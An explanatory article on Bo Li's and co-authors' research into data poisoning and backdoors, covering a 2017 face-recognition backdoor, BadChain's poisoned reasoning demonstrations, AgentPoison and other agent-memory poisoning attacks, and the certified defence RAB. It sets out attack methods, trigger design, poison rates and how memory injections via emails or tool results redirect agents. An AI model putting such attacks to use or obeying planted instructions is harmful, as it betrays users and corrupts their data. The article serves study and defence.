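# Bo Li's research on data poisoning and backdoor attacks

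## Backdoors planted in training data: the 2017 face-recognition study

Bo Li is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on the security and reliability of machine learning. Since 2017, part of that work has concerned data poisoning and backdoors, which give an AI system a hidden behaviour by planting a small amount of data in the material it learns from or looks things up in. According to UChicago's profile page *Bo Li*, Li earned a doctorate at Vanderbilt University in 2016, then worked with the security researcher Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the Illinois faculty in 2018. Li and Song are also among the founders of Virtue AI, a security startup. Meta hired both in June 2026, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Four months later, Meta said it was letting go of the employees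 it had hired from the startup (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). Li did all of the poisoning research with co-authors. Xinyun Chen is the first author of the 2017 study, and Li is the third of five.

### A door lock with a hidden rule

Suppose a company replaces its badge readers with a camera at the door. A face-recognition model matches each visitor to one name on a list of employees, and the door opens if that employee has access. The model learns the faces from a training set, a large collection of photographs each labelled with a person's name. Before training, someone adds a few dozen photographs of various people, all wearing the same purple sunglasses and all labelled with the finance director's name. The trained model still recognises the staff correctly, but anyone wearing those sunglasses gets in as the finance director.

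Data poisoning means altering or adding to the data that a system learns from, or consults, to change its behaviour. The extra photographs are the poison, and they produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker. That signal, here the sunglasses, is the trigger (the 2017 paper calls it a "key"). The result the attacker wants, here the finance director's name, is the target output. The backdoor forms when the company runs its own training program on its own computers, so the attacker does not need to insert malicious code, as they would for a backdoor in ordinary software.

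How alarming such an attack is depends on its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. An attacker who can rewrite the lock's software has little need for poisoned photographs. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that give the result the attacker wants, and the clean accuracy, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that the system gets right. The attacker wants both to be high. If clean accuracy fell, the lock would begin to misread its own staff, and a technician would soon inspect it.

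### What the attacker knows and can do

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, set out to show that a backdoor attack works under weak assumptions. Their attacker does not know the model's design, has never seen the training images, and cannot control the training process. The attacker can only add a small number of images, with labels of their choosing, to the training set. Much of the earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker knew the model or its data, or controlled about a fifth of the training set, and the usual aim was to make the model worse overall. In BadNets, a concurrent project by another group, the attacker also planted backdoors but controlled the training.

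Chen and colleagues consider the most likely attacker to be an insider on the team that collects and labels the photographs, or an intruder who has compromised one member of that team. This is a modest requirement, but it includes control over the labels, which the attacker needs because the attack depends on mislabeled images.

### One photograph or a pattern

The paper tests two kinds of trigger. The simpler one is a single photograph, such as one of the attacker's face. The attacker adds a few copies of it to the training set under the target's name, each with a little random noise so that no two are identical. The attacker wants the model to give the target's name whenever it is shown that photograph or a very similar one.

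The other kind of trigger is a pattern that can go on top of any face: a cartoon picture, a sheet of random noise, a pair of glasses. It is more useful to an attacker because it works for many people, and harder to plant because the model has to learn that the pattern matters and the face beneath it does not. To make the pattern difficult to see, the attacker can blend it into the photograph:

blended image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × image

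The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pattern. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern, α = 0.2 gives a blended brightness of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170, slightly darker than the photograph. With α = 1, the brightness is 50 and the pattern completely replaces the photograph. For glasses, Chen and colleagues applied the formula only where the glasses cover the face.

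The attacker can use a low α in training, to keep the poisoned images inconspicuous to anyone inspecting the data, and a high α later to trigger the backdoor. If the pattern is a pair of glasses, the attacker gets α = 1 at the door by wearing them.

A simplified picture, which is not in the paper, helps explain why a model trained only on a faint pattern responds to a strong one. In this picture, the model scores each image for its likeness to the target by multiplying every pixel by a learned weight and adding up the results. The score of a blended image is then α times the score of the pattern plus (1 − α) times the score of the face. Because α is small in training, the model can fit the wrong labels only by giving the pattern a score high enough to outweigh another person's face. During the attack α is larger, so the pattern contributes more to the total and the face contributes less.

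The measurements show the same trend, although real networks are not linear like this. Chen and colleagues planted 115 images with a noise pattern at α = 0.2. When they tested the trained model, the attack succeeded 1.83% of the time with the pattern at α = 0.1, 53.74% at α = 0.2, and 97.43% at α = 0.5. When they fed in a pattern without a face, the poisoned models always gave the target's name.

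### The experiments

The images came from YouTube Aligned Face, a public collection of faces cut from video frames. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They split these into separate sets for training, for making poisoned examples and for testing, so that the simulated attacker never used a training image. Most of the experiments used DeepID, a nine-layer network they trained from scratch. Others used VGG-Face, a much deeper network that another group had trained on other faces. A prediction counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, as a cautious access system might require.

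Some of the results for DeepID:

| Trigger | α in training | α at use | Planted images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | n/a | n/a | 5 | 100% |
| Cartoon over the whole image | 0.02 | 0.2 | 115 | 83.00% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97.43% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-frame glasses, large | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | 7.25% |
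| Black-frame glasses, medium size | 0.2 | 1 | 115 | 22.13% |

Poisoning barely changed the models' accuracy on clean images. The unpoisoned DeepID model classified 97.83% of the test images correctly, and the models poisoned with glasses scored between 97.50% and 98.00%. The largest drop was to 95.59%, in a model poisoned with 1,154 images containing the cartoon. Glasses of a different design never set off the backdoor, so the models had learned to respond to the specific trigger rather than to glasses in general.

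The first row of the table is the most striking and probably the least informative. Chen and colleagues repeated the single-photograph attack ten times, with a different photograph and target each time, and it always worked. But they tested it on the trigger photograph and on 20 new copies that look identical to a human, with noise of at most 5 brightness levels out of 255. The experiment shows that a large network will memorise a wrong answer after five near-identical examples, but not that an attacker who turned up on another day, in different light, would get the same answer.

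The glasses are a better test because the model has to recognize the trigger on faces that never appeared with it in training. The choice of glasses also matters a lot. With 57 planted images, the faint purple sunglasses worked but the faint black frames almost entirely failed, and the black frames needed about ten times as many images to reach the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses cover more of the face around the eyes, which gives the model more to learn from. With 577 planted images, every pair they tried had a success rate above 90%.

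### How small is 57 images?

The arithmetic here is not from the paper. All 57 poisoned images carry the same name, so they make up a much larger share of the images under that name than of the whole training set. An average person in the collection has 600,000 / 1,283 ≈ 468 images, so for an average target the poison makes up 57 / (468 + 57), or about 11%, of the images the model sees under that name. People usually quote the poison rate, which is the share of the whole training set. That is 57 out of 600,000, or about 0.01%, and it makes the attack's success seem almost inexplicable.

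Some people had far more images than others, so for each epoch (one round of training) Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person at random, 115,470 in all. If the planted images were in the same pool as the target's real ones, about 10 of the target's 90 images in each epoch would have been poison. If they were added to the 90, the share would have been 57 of 147, or 39%. The poison counts are weak evidence for the second reading. They were 57, 115, 577 and 1,154, which are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down, so the team seems to have calculated the amount of poison as a percentage of one epoch rather than of the full collection.

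On either reading, the poisoned examples appeared often enough in training for the model to learn them as a normal part of the target's appearance. This would imply, though the study did not test it, that adding thousands of new people to the training set does little to dilute the poison, while adding more photographs of the target dilutes it considerably.

### Real glasses on real people

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with real glasses worn in front of a camera, rather than glasses pasted onto photographs with software. They had five friends wear the same pair of sunglasses and the same pair of reading glasses, and photographed each friend in each pair from five angles, which gave 50 photographs. For each friend in turn, they planted the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses in the training data, added between 0 and 180 digitally edited images, and tested the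 model on the five photographs of the friend they had left out.

With the sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph after 40 planted images, but the other three never reached 100%, even after 200. The reading glasses were less effective. After 80 planted images, each person passed in at least one of their five test photographs (20%). Chen and colleagues considered this a severe threat, arguing that some angle works for any person. An attacker at an unattended door can try several angles. But a sample of five people and two pairs of glasses is too small to establish how often the attack would work for other people.

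Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called these results "mixed" and ran a larger test, with 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers and seven everyday objects as triggers. On one common network, six of the objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, succeeded at least 98% of the time, while clip-on earrings succeeded 69% of the time. Wenger and colleagues traced the earrings' lower success rate to their position at the edge of the face, since face-recognition models rely most on the middle. That fits the earlier difference between sunglasses and thin frames.

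So physical triggers can work well. Wenger and colleagues needed to poison 15–25% of the training set, a much higher rate than in the 2017 study, mostly because their training set was small. It held only about 430 clean photographs, so a 25% poison rate is roughly 140 images, which is in the same range as the counts from 2017.

### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues also tried to detect their own attack. Their first idea was to count the images under each label, since a target with extra images might stand out. This fails because some people already have many times more images than others in the clean data. That argument is convincing for 57 extra images but less so for the larger attacks, because 577 images would more than double an average target's total, and a company that knew how many photographs it had taken of each employee would notice.

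The researchers then tried to filter out unusual images by computing the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images and discarding the 5% furthest from it. This meant discarding about 30,000 images, far more than a real operator would accept, yet it removed none of the poisoned images in either the single-photograph attack or the faint-glasses attack. The method missed them because they are ordinary faces with the wrong names attached, and it ignores the names.

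The last defence was to start from a model trained on clean data. The first 37 of VGG-Face's 38 layers had been trained on 2.6 million images that the attacker never touched, and Chen and colleagues retrained only the final layer on the poisoned set. This made some attacks harder. The faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 images to pass a 90% success rate, up from 57. But the single photograph still worked with five images, and the noise pattern became easier to plant, with 11 images enough for 99.86% success. The clean layers gave no extra protection against the real glasses. One friend in reading glasses passed as the target every time after 20 planted images, whereas 200 had not been enough against DeepID.

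These were simple defences, and researchers soon proposed better ones. Wenger and colleagues tested four of the newer defences against their physical triggers, and all four performed poorly. They were designed for digital patterns, which leave a more distinct trace inside the network than a real scarf or pair of glasses. Even recent methods find physical triggers only some of the time. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) examined a compromised network and tried to identify the object that triggered the backdoor. Their method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

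### Wrong labels, and attacks that do without them

An obvious objection to the 2017 attack is that it does nothing to hide the false labels. Chen and colleagues made the glasses pattern hard to notice, but anyone who knows either person can still see that a photograph of one is labeled with the other's name.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) measured how many poisoned images an inspector might find after a BadNets-style attack on a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They trained a basic classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how strongly the classifier disagreed with each label. The top 300 included about 20 poisoned images, many of them plainly mislabelled. One person could check those 300 in an hour and discover the attack, but removing the 20 would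 leave 80 poisoned images, and Turner and colleagues found that about 75 were enough to plant this backdoor. An inspector would therefore have to treat the first few finds as a reason to distrust the whole batch. Faces may be harder to check than animals, since most people can tell a bird from a dog but could not sort photographs of 1,283 strangers.

An attacker can avoid the problem by planting correctly labeled images, a method called clean-label poisoning. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it for a different kind of goal in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one specific image that it will be given later, for example by labeling a particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. The attacker slightly alters a real picture of a frog so that a person still sees a frog, but the network's internal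 representation of the picture nearly matches that of the airplane. Someone then correctly labels the altered picture "frog". When the model learns to classify that picture as a frog, it may also start classifying the airplane as one.

This attack has no trigger, so by the definitions above it is data poisoning without a backdoor. It changes the model's answer for only one chosen image, so it wouldn't work for a second person wearing the same glasses. But the attacker doesn't need control over the labels or access to the input when the model is used. Shafahi and colleagues point out that someone could leave poisoned images on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up.

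Unlike Chen and colleagues' attacker, this one has to know the model. The results also depend heavily on how the victim trains. When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network to tell dogs from fish, a single planted image succeeded in all 1,099 trials. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to an easy set-up, since the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When the victim retrained every layer, one image was not enough, because the network adjusted its early layers and learned to tell the poison from the target. Fifty planted images succeeded about 60% of the time, but only after the team blended a faint copy of the target into each, much as Chen and colleagues had blended glasses into their images.

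Turner and colleagues returned to backdoor attacks, using correctly labelled images. Simply adding a trigger to such images does not work well, because the model can recognise a bird, for example, without using the trigger. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack passed 50% success on only one class out of ten. So they first altered the images to make them harder for a model, but not a person, to recognise, which left the trigger as the easiest clue. With 75 of these images, the attack passed 50% on half of the classes. A fainter trigger required about 300. As in the 2017 study, showing the model a full-strength trigger after training it on a faint one made the attack more successful. The success rate rose to nearly 100% wherever the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time.

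The 2017 attack relies on false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, rates clean-label poison, which is correctly labelled, as far harder to detect than mislabelled poison, which label checks can expose. But according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often, so an insider who can write the labels has good reason to keep using false ones.

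## Backdoors planted in prompts and agent memory: BadChain and AgentPoison

The 2017 attack requires adding photographs to a training set. Outsiders have a harder time tampering with the training of a commercial language model, whose developer controls the process and keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) on its own servers. Customers can only send text and read the reply. In 2024 Li and co-authors published two attacks that work after training. BadChain poisons the prompt, and AgentPoison poisons the records that an AI agent looks up.

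### Worked examples and retrieved records

A prompt is the text that a language model receives. It often includes demonstrations, which are worked examples of how to answer. Someone who wants customer complaints sorted by topic might put three labeled complaints before an unlabeled one, and the model will usually continue the pattern. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect its answers only while they are in the prompt.

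In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes the steps between the question and the answer. For example, three pens at £2 each cost £6, and adding a £4 notebook makes £10, so the answer is 10. The model then tends to write out steps for the new question too, and gets more multi-step problems right.

An agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions. It often selects its own demonstrations from a memory or knowledge base of earlier cases. A program called an embedder turns each record and each new query into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. In a step called retrieval, the agent copies the few records whose lists are closest to the query's into its prompt.

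In both BadChain and AgentPoison, the model follows a pattern in text it has just received. Anyone who can edit that text can change the model's behaviour without access to the training data or the weights.

### One extra step

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) alters some of the demonstrations in a chain-of-thought prompt. Each altered demonstration has a trigger in the question, an extra reasoning step after the original steps, and the wrong answer that follows from the extra step. When a new question contains the trigger, the model tends to add the same step to its reasoning.

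In the paper's example, a user asks for a GDP forecast in a prompt that contains the trigger. The model correctly calculates 20.8284, then adds the planted step, which multiplies the result by 2.1, and answers 43.74. Because most of the reasoning is sound, the answer looks more trustworthy than a wrong number given without reasoning. Without the trigger, the model should answer 20.8284.

Xiang and colleagues tested BadChain on six benchmarks. Three contain maths problems (GSM8K, ASDiv and the harder MATH), and the other three contain multiple-choice commonsense questions (CSQA), true-or-false questions (StrategyQA) and puzzles about joining the last letters of words (Letter). The attacker aimed to multiply the answer by 2.1 in the maths problems, shift the choice by one option in CSQA, swap true and false in StrategyQA, and reverse the order of the letters in Letter. The average attack success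 rate was 76.6% on Llama2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4.

An earlier attack used triggers and wrong answers but no extra step, and its success rate never exceeded 18.3% on these tasks. The step seems to matter because it gives the model a rule to copy, whereas a wrong answer alone contradicts the reasoning above it. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger, it usually described an additional operation if the demonstrations contained the step. Otherwise, it said the trigger had no significant role. These explanations agree with the success rates, though a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence about what happened inside it.

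Those rates mainly measure how often the planted step appears. Xiang and colleagues also report how often the final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted. This is harder to achieve because the model has to solve the problem correctly before altering the result. On MATH, the attack's success rate against Llama2 was 89.1% by the first measure and 6.7% by the second. Even against GPT-4, it dropped from 95.3% to 47.7%. The difference may not matter to an attacker who just wants wrong answers, but it would matter to one who wants a forecast inflated by a chosen factor. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a defence tested on BadChain-style demonstrations, keeps the two measures separate for this reason, and also counts how often the model identifies the planted step.

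The backdoor was sometimes noticeable or unreliable. Accuracy on questions without the trigger barely changed in most tests, but on MATH one version of the attack cut GPT-3.5's from 59.6% to 42.6%. When Xiang and colleagues moved the trigger from the end of the question to the middle, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97.0% to 6.0% on GSM8K, though it stayed above 90% on StrategyQA and Letter.

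### Are better reasoners more vulnerable?

Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to the attack. This is plausible, since a model that follows worked examples closely will also follow a bad one. They also found that generating ten answers and taking the majority, a common way to improve answers, left the attack at least as successful in 41 of 48 comparisons.

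But the comparison covers only four models, all from 2023, and the middle two don't fit the trend. In the paper's tests without an attack, GPT-3.5 answered about 76% of questions correctly on average and PaLM2 about 66%, yet the attack worked slightly more often on PaLM2. The trend depends on Llama2 at the bottom and GPT-4 at the top.

In *BackdoorLLM*, Yige Li (not Bo Li), Huang and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on five Llama models. Model sizes below are in billions of weights.

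| Model | GSM8K accuracy, no attack | GSM8K, planted step appears | GSM8K, exact target answer | CSQA, planted step appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% | 21.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.0% | 81.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Li and colleagues read these results as support for the original claim. The GSM8K results do support it, though the steepest rise is in exact target answers, which a model that solves more problems will reach more often anyway. The other benchmarks show no steady trend. Some rates are also far below those in the original study. On ASDiv, the planted step appeared in 33.1% of Llama 2 70B's answers, while Xiang and colleagues had reported 83.7% with the same kind of trigger. The original study used random samples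 and the retest used the full datasets, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

The retest also doesn't show whether the models stayed accurate without the trigger. For StrategyQA, each model's accuracy under attack and its rate of target answers add up to almost exactly 100%, so both figures must come from questions that contained the trigger.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, states the finding more cautiously, as an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. That caution seems right, because Li and colleagues found that backdoors planted by editing a model's weights worked less well on the larger models.

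None of these models was trained to produce long chains of thought before answering, as current reasoning models are. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack, *DarkMind*, on OpenAI's o1, which is a reasoning model. They hid a backdoor in the instructions of a customised chatbot and reported success rates above 93.8% across several kinds of reasoning, so training a model to reason at length does not by itself protect it. But DarkMind gives the model explicit hidden instructions, and a model that follows those might still reject a strange step in a worked example.

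### Scrambling the examples

Xiang and colleagues tried two defences that alter the demonstrations before they reach the model. One shuffles the order of the reasoning steps in each demonstration, and the other shuffles all the words in those steps. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, shuffling the steps cut the attack's success rate from 97.0% to 37.7%, and shuffling the words cut it to 0.4%. But both defences also reduced accuracy when the demonstrations were clean, from 91.2% to 83.6% with shuffled steps and to 53.5% with shuffled words.

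BadChain concludes that the defences are ineffective overall, which is fair for maths but too harsh for the commonsense questions. On StrategyQA, shuffling the words cut the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 0.7%, while accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.0%. On CSQA, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.3% and accuracy from 86.2% to 82.4%. An operator might well accept losing about four points of accuracy for this protection, at least until someone designs an attack that survives shuffling.

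### Who can change the prompt?

BadChain requires the attacker to plant demonstrations in the prompt and insert the trigger into the user's question. The most obvious objection is that someone with that much control could presumably just change the question.

Xiang and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could tamper with a user's prompt. In one, the user buys the prompt from a malicious prompt-writing service. In the other, the attacker intercepts the prompt on its way to the model by compromising the chatbot or a tool that formats the input.

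In the first scenario, a backdoor is useful to the attacker because a customer can test the purchased prompt, see correct answers and put it to use. But a seller who supplies only the demonstrations has no obvious way to put the trigger in the customer's later questions. The 2017 attacker did not have this problem because they wore the glasses themselves. An interceptor can add the trigger to the questions, but could also do cruder damage without a backdoor, so BadChain mainly adds concealment.

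Guo and colleagues call attacks of this kind a severe but largely theoretical threat. In their attack, the chatbot's developer writes the hidden instructions, and the trigger can appear in the model's own reasoning, so nobody has to tamper with the question. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attack that poisons only the written-out reasoning in fine-tuning examples. This attack doesn't change the prompt, but unlike the prompt-based attacks, it requires access to training.

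### AgentPoison

Poisoned demonstrations can last longer in an agent's memory, where an attacker can plant a record once and wait for the agent to retrieve it. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) developed AgentPoison to attack agents this way. (The first author, Zhaorun Chen, is not the Chen who led the 2017 study.) They assume the attacker can add a few records to the agent's database and knows how its embedder works, but cannot retrain anything. The user's query must also contain the trigger. They suggest that an attacker could reach the database when the memory is hosted by an outside company or when the agent uses a knowledge base that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

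A planted record has no effect unless the agent retrieves it from among thousands of others. The agent retrieves the records closest to its query in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. Chen and colleagues chose the trigger's wording so that any query containing it lands in an otherwise empty part of this space. The planted records contain the same wording, so they land there too and are the query's nearest neighbours. Once retrieved, they act as demonstrations of the harmful action. A query without the trigger lands among the ordinary records and retrieves those.

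Chen and colleagues attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records. They aimed to cause harms such as a sudden stop on the road and the deletion of patient data. They tested each agent with two language models and two kinds of embedder. The table gives averages of the paper's results over those four combinations.

| Agent | Records in memory | Planted records | Poison rate | Planted records retrieved | End-to-end success |
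|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Health records | about 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

AgentPoison's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent, with a poison rate below 0.1%. The 80% matches the overall retrieval rate of 81.2%, which is how often the agent retrieved only planted records. End-to-end success, where the harm actually occurred, averaged 62.6%. For question answering, even the retrieval rate was below 80%, and the health agent's poison rate was almost three times the stated limit. The health agent's memory originally held only four records. The researchers added about 700 because almost every attack they tried succeeded against such a small memory.

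The end-to-end success rate seems to count ordinary wrong answers as successful attacks. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also ran BadChain against the agents, using a trigger that was not designed for retrieval. In one question-answering test, it retrieved the planted records in just 1.2% of cases, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. The same agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly with no attack. AgentPoison scored 72.5% in that test, and the difference of about 27 points is a better measure of its effect than the total.

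A rough calculation supports this. The retrieval rate multiplied by the share of those cases in which the agent then chose the harmful action averages about 49% across all twelve combinations. The other successes must have come from cases where only some of the retrieved records were planted, or from ordinary failures. Running the agents on triggered queries with a clean memory would have distinguished between the two, but the main results don't include that test.

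The evidence for the retrieval result is much stronger. With a single planted record, the attack reached a retrieval rate of 62.0%, and triggers designed for one embedder often worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

### Poisoning memory without access to it

Later researchers mostly accepted that poisoned memories are dangerous and asked whether a weaker attacker could plant them. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), including BadChain's first author Zhen Xiang, assumed an attacker who is just another user of the agent. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to write and store the bad records itself. The trigger is something the victim will mention anyway, such as their patient number, and the planted reasoning directs the agent to another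 patient's data. Unlike AgentPoison, this attack doesn't require tampering with the database or the victim's query.

The attack, called MINJA, planted its records 98.2% of the time and later produced the malicious reasoning in 76.8% of test queries. However, it needs a memory that all users share, and in the health and shopping tests the attacker was unusually active, sending 15 queries for every 50 harmless ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of patient records but stayed above 80% on the other two datasets in that test. They report that the attack also works on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

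The attacks were hard to detect. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag queries that swapped one patient for another, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient records but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the patient records.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the agent and only sends an email or calendar invitation to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. In one example, the email gives the attacker's address as a colleague's new one. The assistant saves this as a fact, and the next time the user asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four language models, the assistants stored the poisoned information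 about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable design treated memories as past examples rather than established facts.

A ChatGPT-based detector caught 85% of the emails that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Torres and colleagues had more success screening memories both before saving them and before using them. The strictest version of this screening brought average attack success below 12% on three of the four models and to about 20% on the smallest. The attackers in these tests did not know about the screening and did not try to get around it.

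The newest results suggest that the success of these attacks depends heavily on how the memory works. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to the result of a single tool call, then let agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna continue with a series of ordinary tasks. The instruction affected at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tailoring the wording to each system raised the range to 30.1–71.0%. With the untailored wording, Graphiti, one of the systems, stored the instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because it retrieves short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the original text.

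A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack on every system because the planted text had more ordinary memories to compete with. When the systems started with about 50 earlier sessions, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in a system called Letta, though with Memora it still affected at least one task in 45.2% of runs. AgentPoison avoids most of the competition from other memories by sending triggered queries to an empty part of the map, which is why its 20 records were retrieved so often from among 23,000. But the attacker in Torres and colleagues' study only has to send an email, while AgentPoison's attacker has to know the embedder and get a trigger into the user's query.

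## Defences from Li's group and what they guarantee

Researchers usually test a backdoor defence by planting backdoors with several known methods, applying the defence, and measuring how often the triggers still work. A low attack success rate is good evidence that the defence stops those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop one designed later to evade it. Certified robustness is a stronger claim, a mathematical guarantee that a prediction will not change while the attack stays within a stated limit. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only within that limit, so a defence certified for a tiny limit may be less useful in practice than one with no guarantee.

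Li has co-written defences of both kinds. (The name Bo Li is common, but all five of the papers credited to Li below give the University of Illinois as Li's affiliation.)

### Training on noisy copies

In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed what they describe as the first certified defence against backdoors. It extends randomised smoothing, a technique developed to defend against attackers who alter the image shown to a trained model. In ordinary smoothing, the model classifies many noisy copies of the image, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The noise masks small alterations, so they barely change how often the model gives each answer.

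RAB adds the noise to the training data instead. The defender copies the training set, which may contain poison, and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value in every image. The defender trains a model on this noisy copy, then repeats this with fresh noise until there are hundreds of models. The models vote on how to classify each new image.

These models are trained only on noisy images and do badly on clean ones, so the defender adds noise to the new image too. Each model has a fixed noise pattern, which a program computes from the model's file. Because the pattern never changes, it counts as part of the model and the proof still holds.

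Suppose the attacker has added the same pattern to r training images. The vote on a new image cannot change as long as

size of the pattern < σ / (2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. pA is the winning answer's share of the vote and pB is the runner-up's. Since a few hundred models cover only a sample of the possible noisy training sets, RAB uses a cautious low estimate of pA and a high one of pB. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

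The proof treats the problem as telling apart two noisy training sets, one with the pattern and one without. The pattern shifts the centre of the noise by √r times the pattern's size, or s in units of σ. In the worst case, this shift cuts the winner's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s) and raises the runner-up's from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s), where Φ turns a position back into a share. The winner stays ahead if s is less than half the distance between the starting positions, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB), which rearranges to the formula above.

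With σ = 1, pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and r = 100, the limit is 1/20 × 2.56, or about 0.13. A pattern of size 0.1 gives s = 1, so the winner would keep at least 61% of the vote and the runner-up could reach at most 39%.

A limit of 0.13 is very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by 0.05 is hard to notice, but the size of that change is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, which is more than 20 times the limit. Even if the attacker had poisoned only one image, the limit would be 1.28, still less than 2.8.

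The formula restricts the training pattern but not the one in the image the attacker presents later. The guarantee would therefore still apply to the 2017 attack, in which Chen and colleagues planted faint glasses in the training images and then used solid ones, as long as the faint pattern was small enough. Weber and colleagues prove that this limit on the pattern's size is the largest that can be guaranteed from the two vote shares alone.

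### What RAB certified

Weber and colleagues tested RAB on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, the small pictures of animals and vehicles that Turner and colleagues had used; and ImageNette, a set of larger photographs of ten kinds of object. They took trained models and fine-tuned them on a small set containing the poison. The triggers were one altered pixel, four altered pixels, or a faint noise pattern over the whole image, and all had size 0.1. The ranges in the table cover the three triggers.

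| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Models trained | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of training data used for fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7–92.9% | 59.4–60.5% | 93.0–94.8% |
| Clean accuracy, RAB | 92.6% | 56.7–56.8% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Triggered images RAB got right | 39.6–41.2% | 42.8–42.9% | 29.9–38.6% |
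| Certified accuracy on triggered images | 23.1–24.1% | 24.1–24.5% | 9.2–15.9% |

The last two rows count only triggered images that had fooled the undefended model, so that model scores zero on them. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the guarantee holds and the answer is correct. RAB therefore gave a correct, guaranteed answer for about a quarter of the successful attacks on the two simpler datasets and about an eighth on ImageNette.

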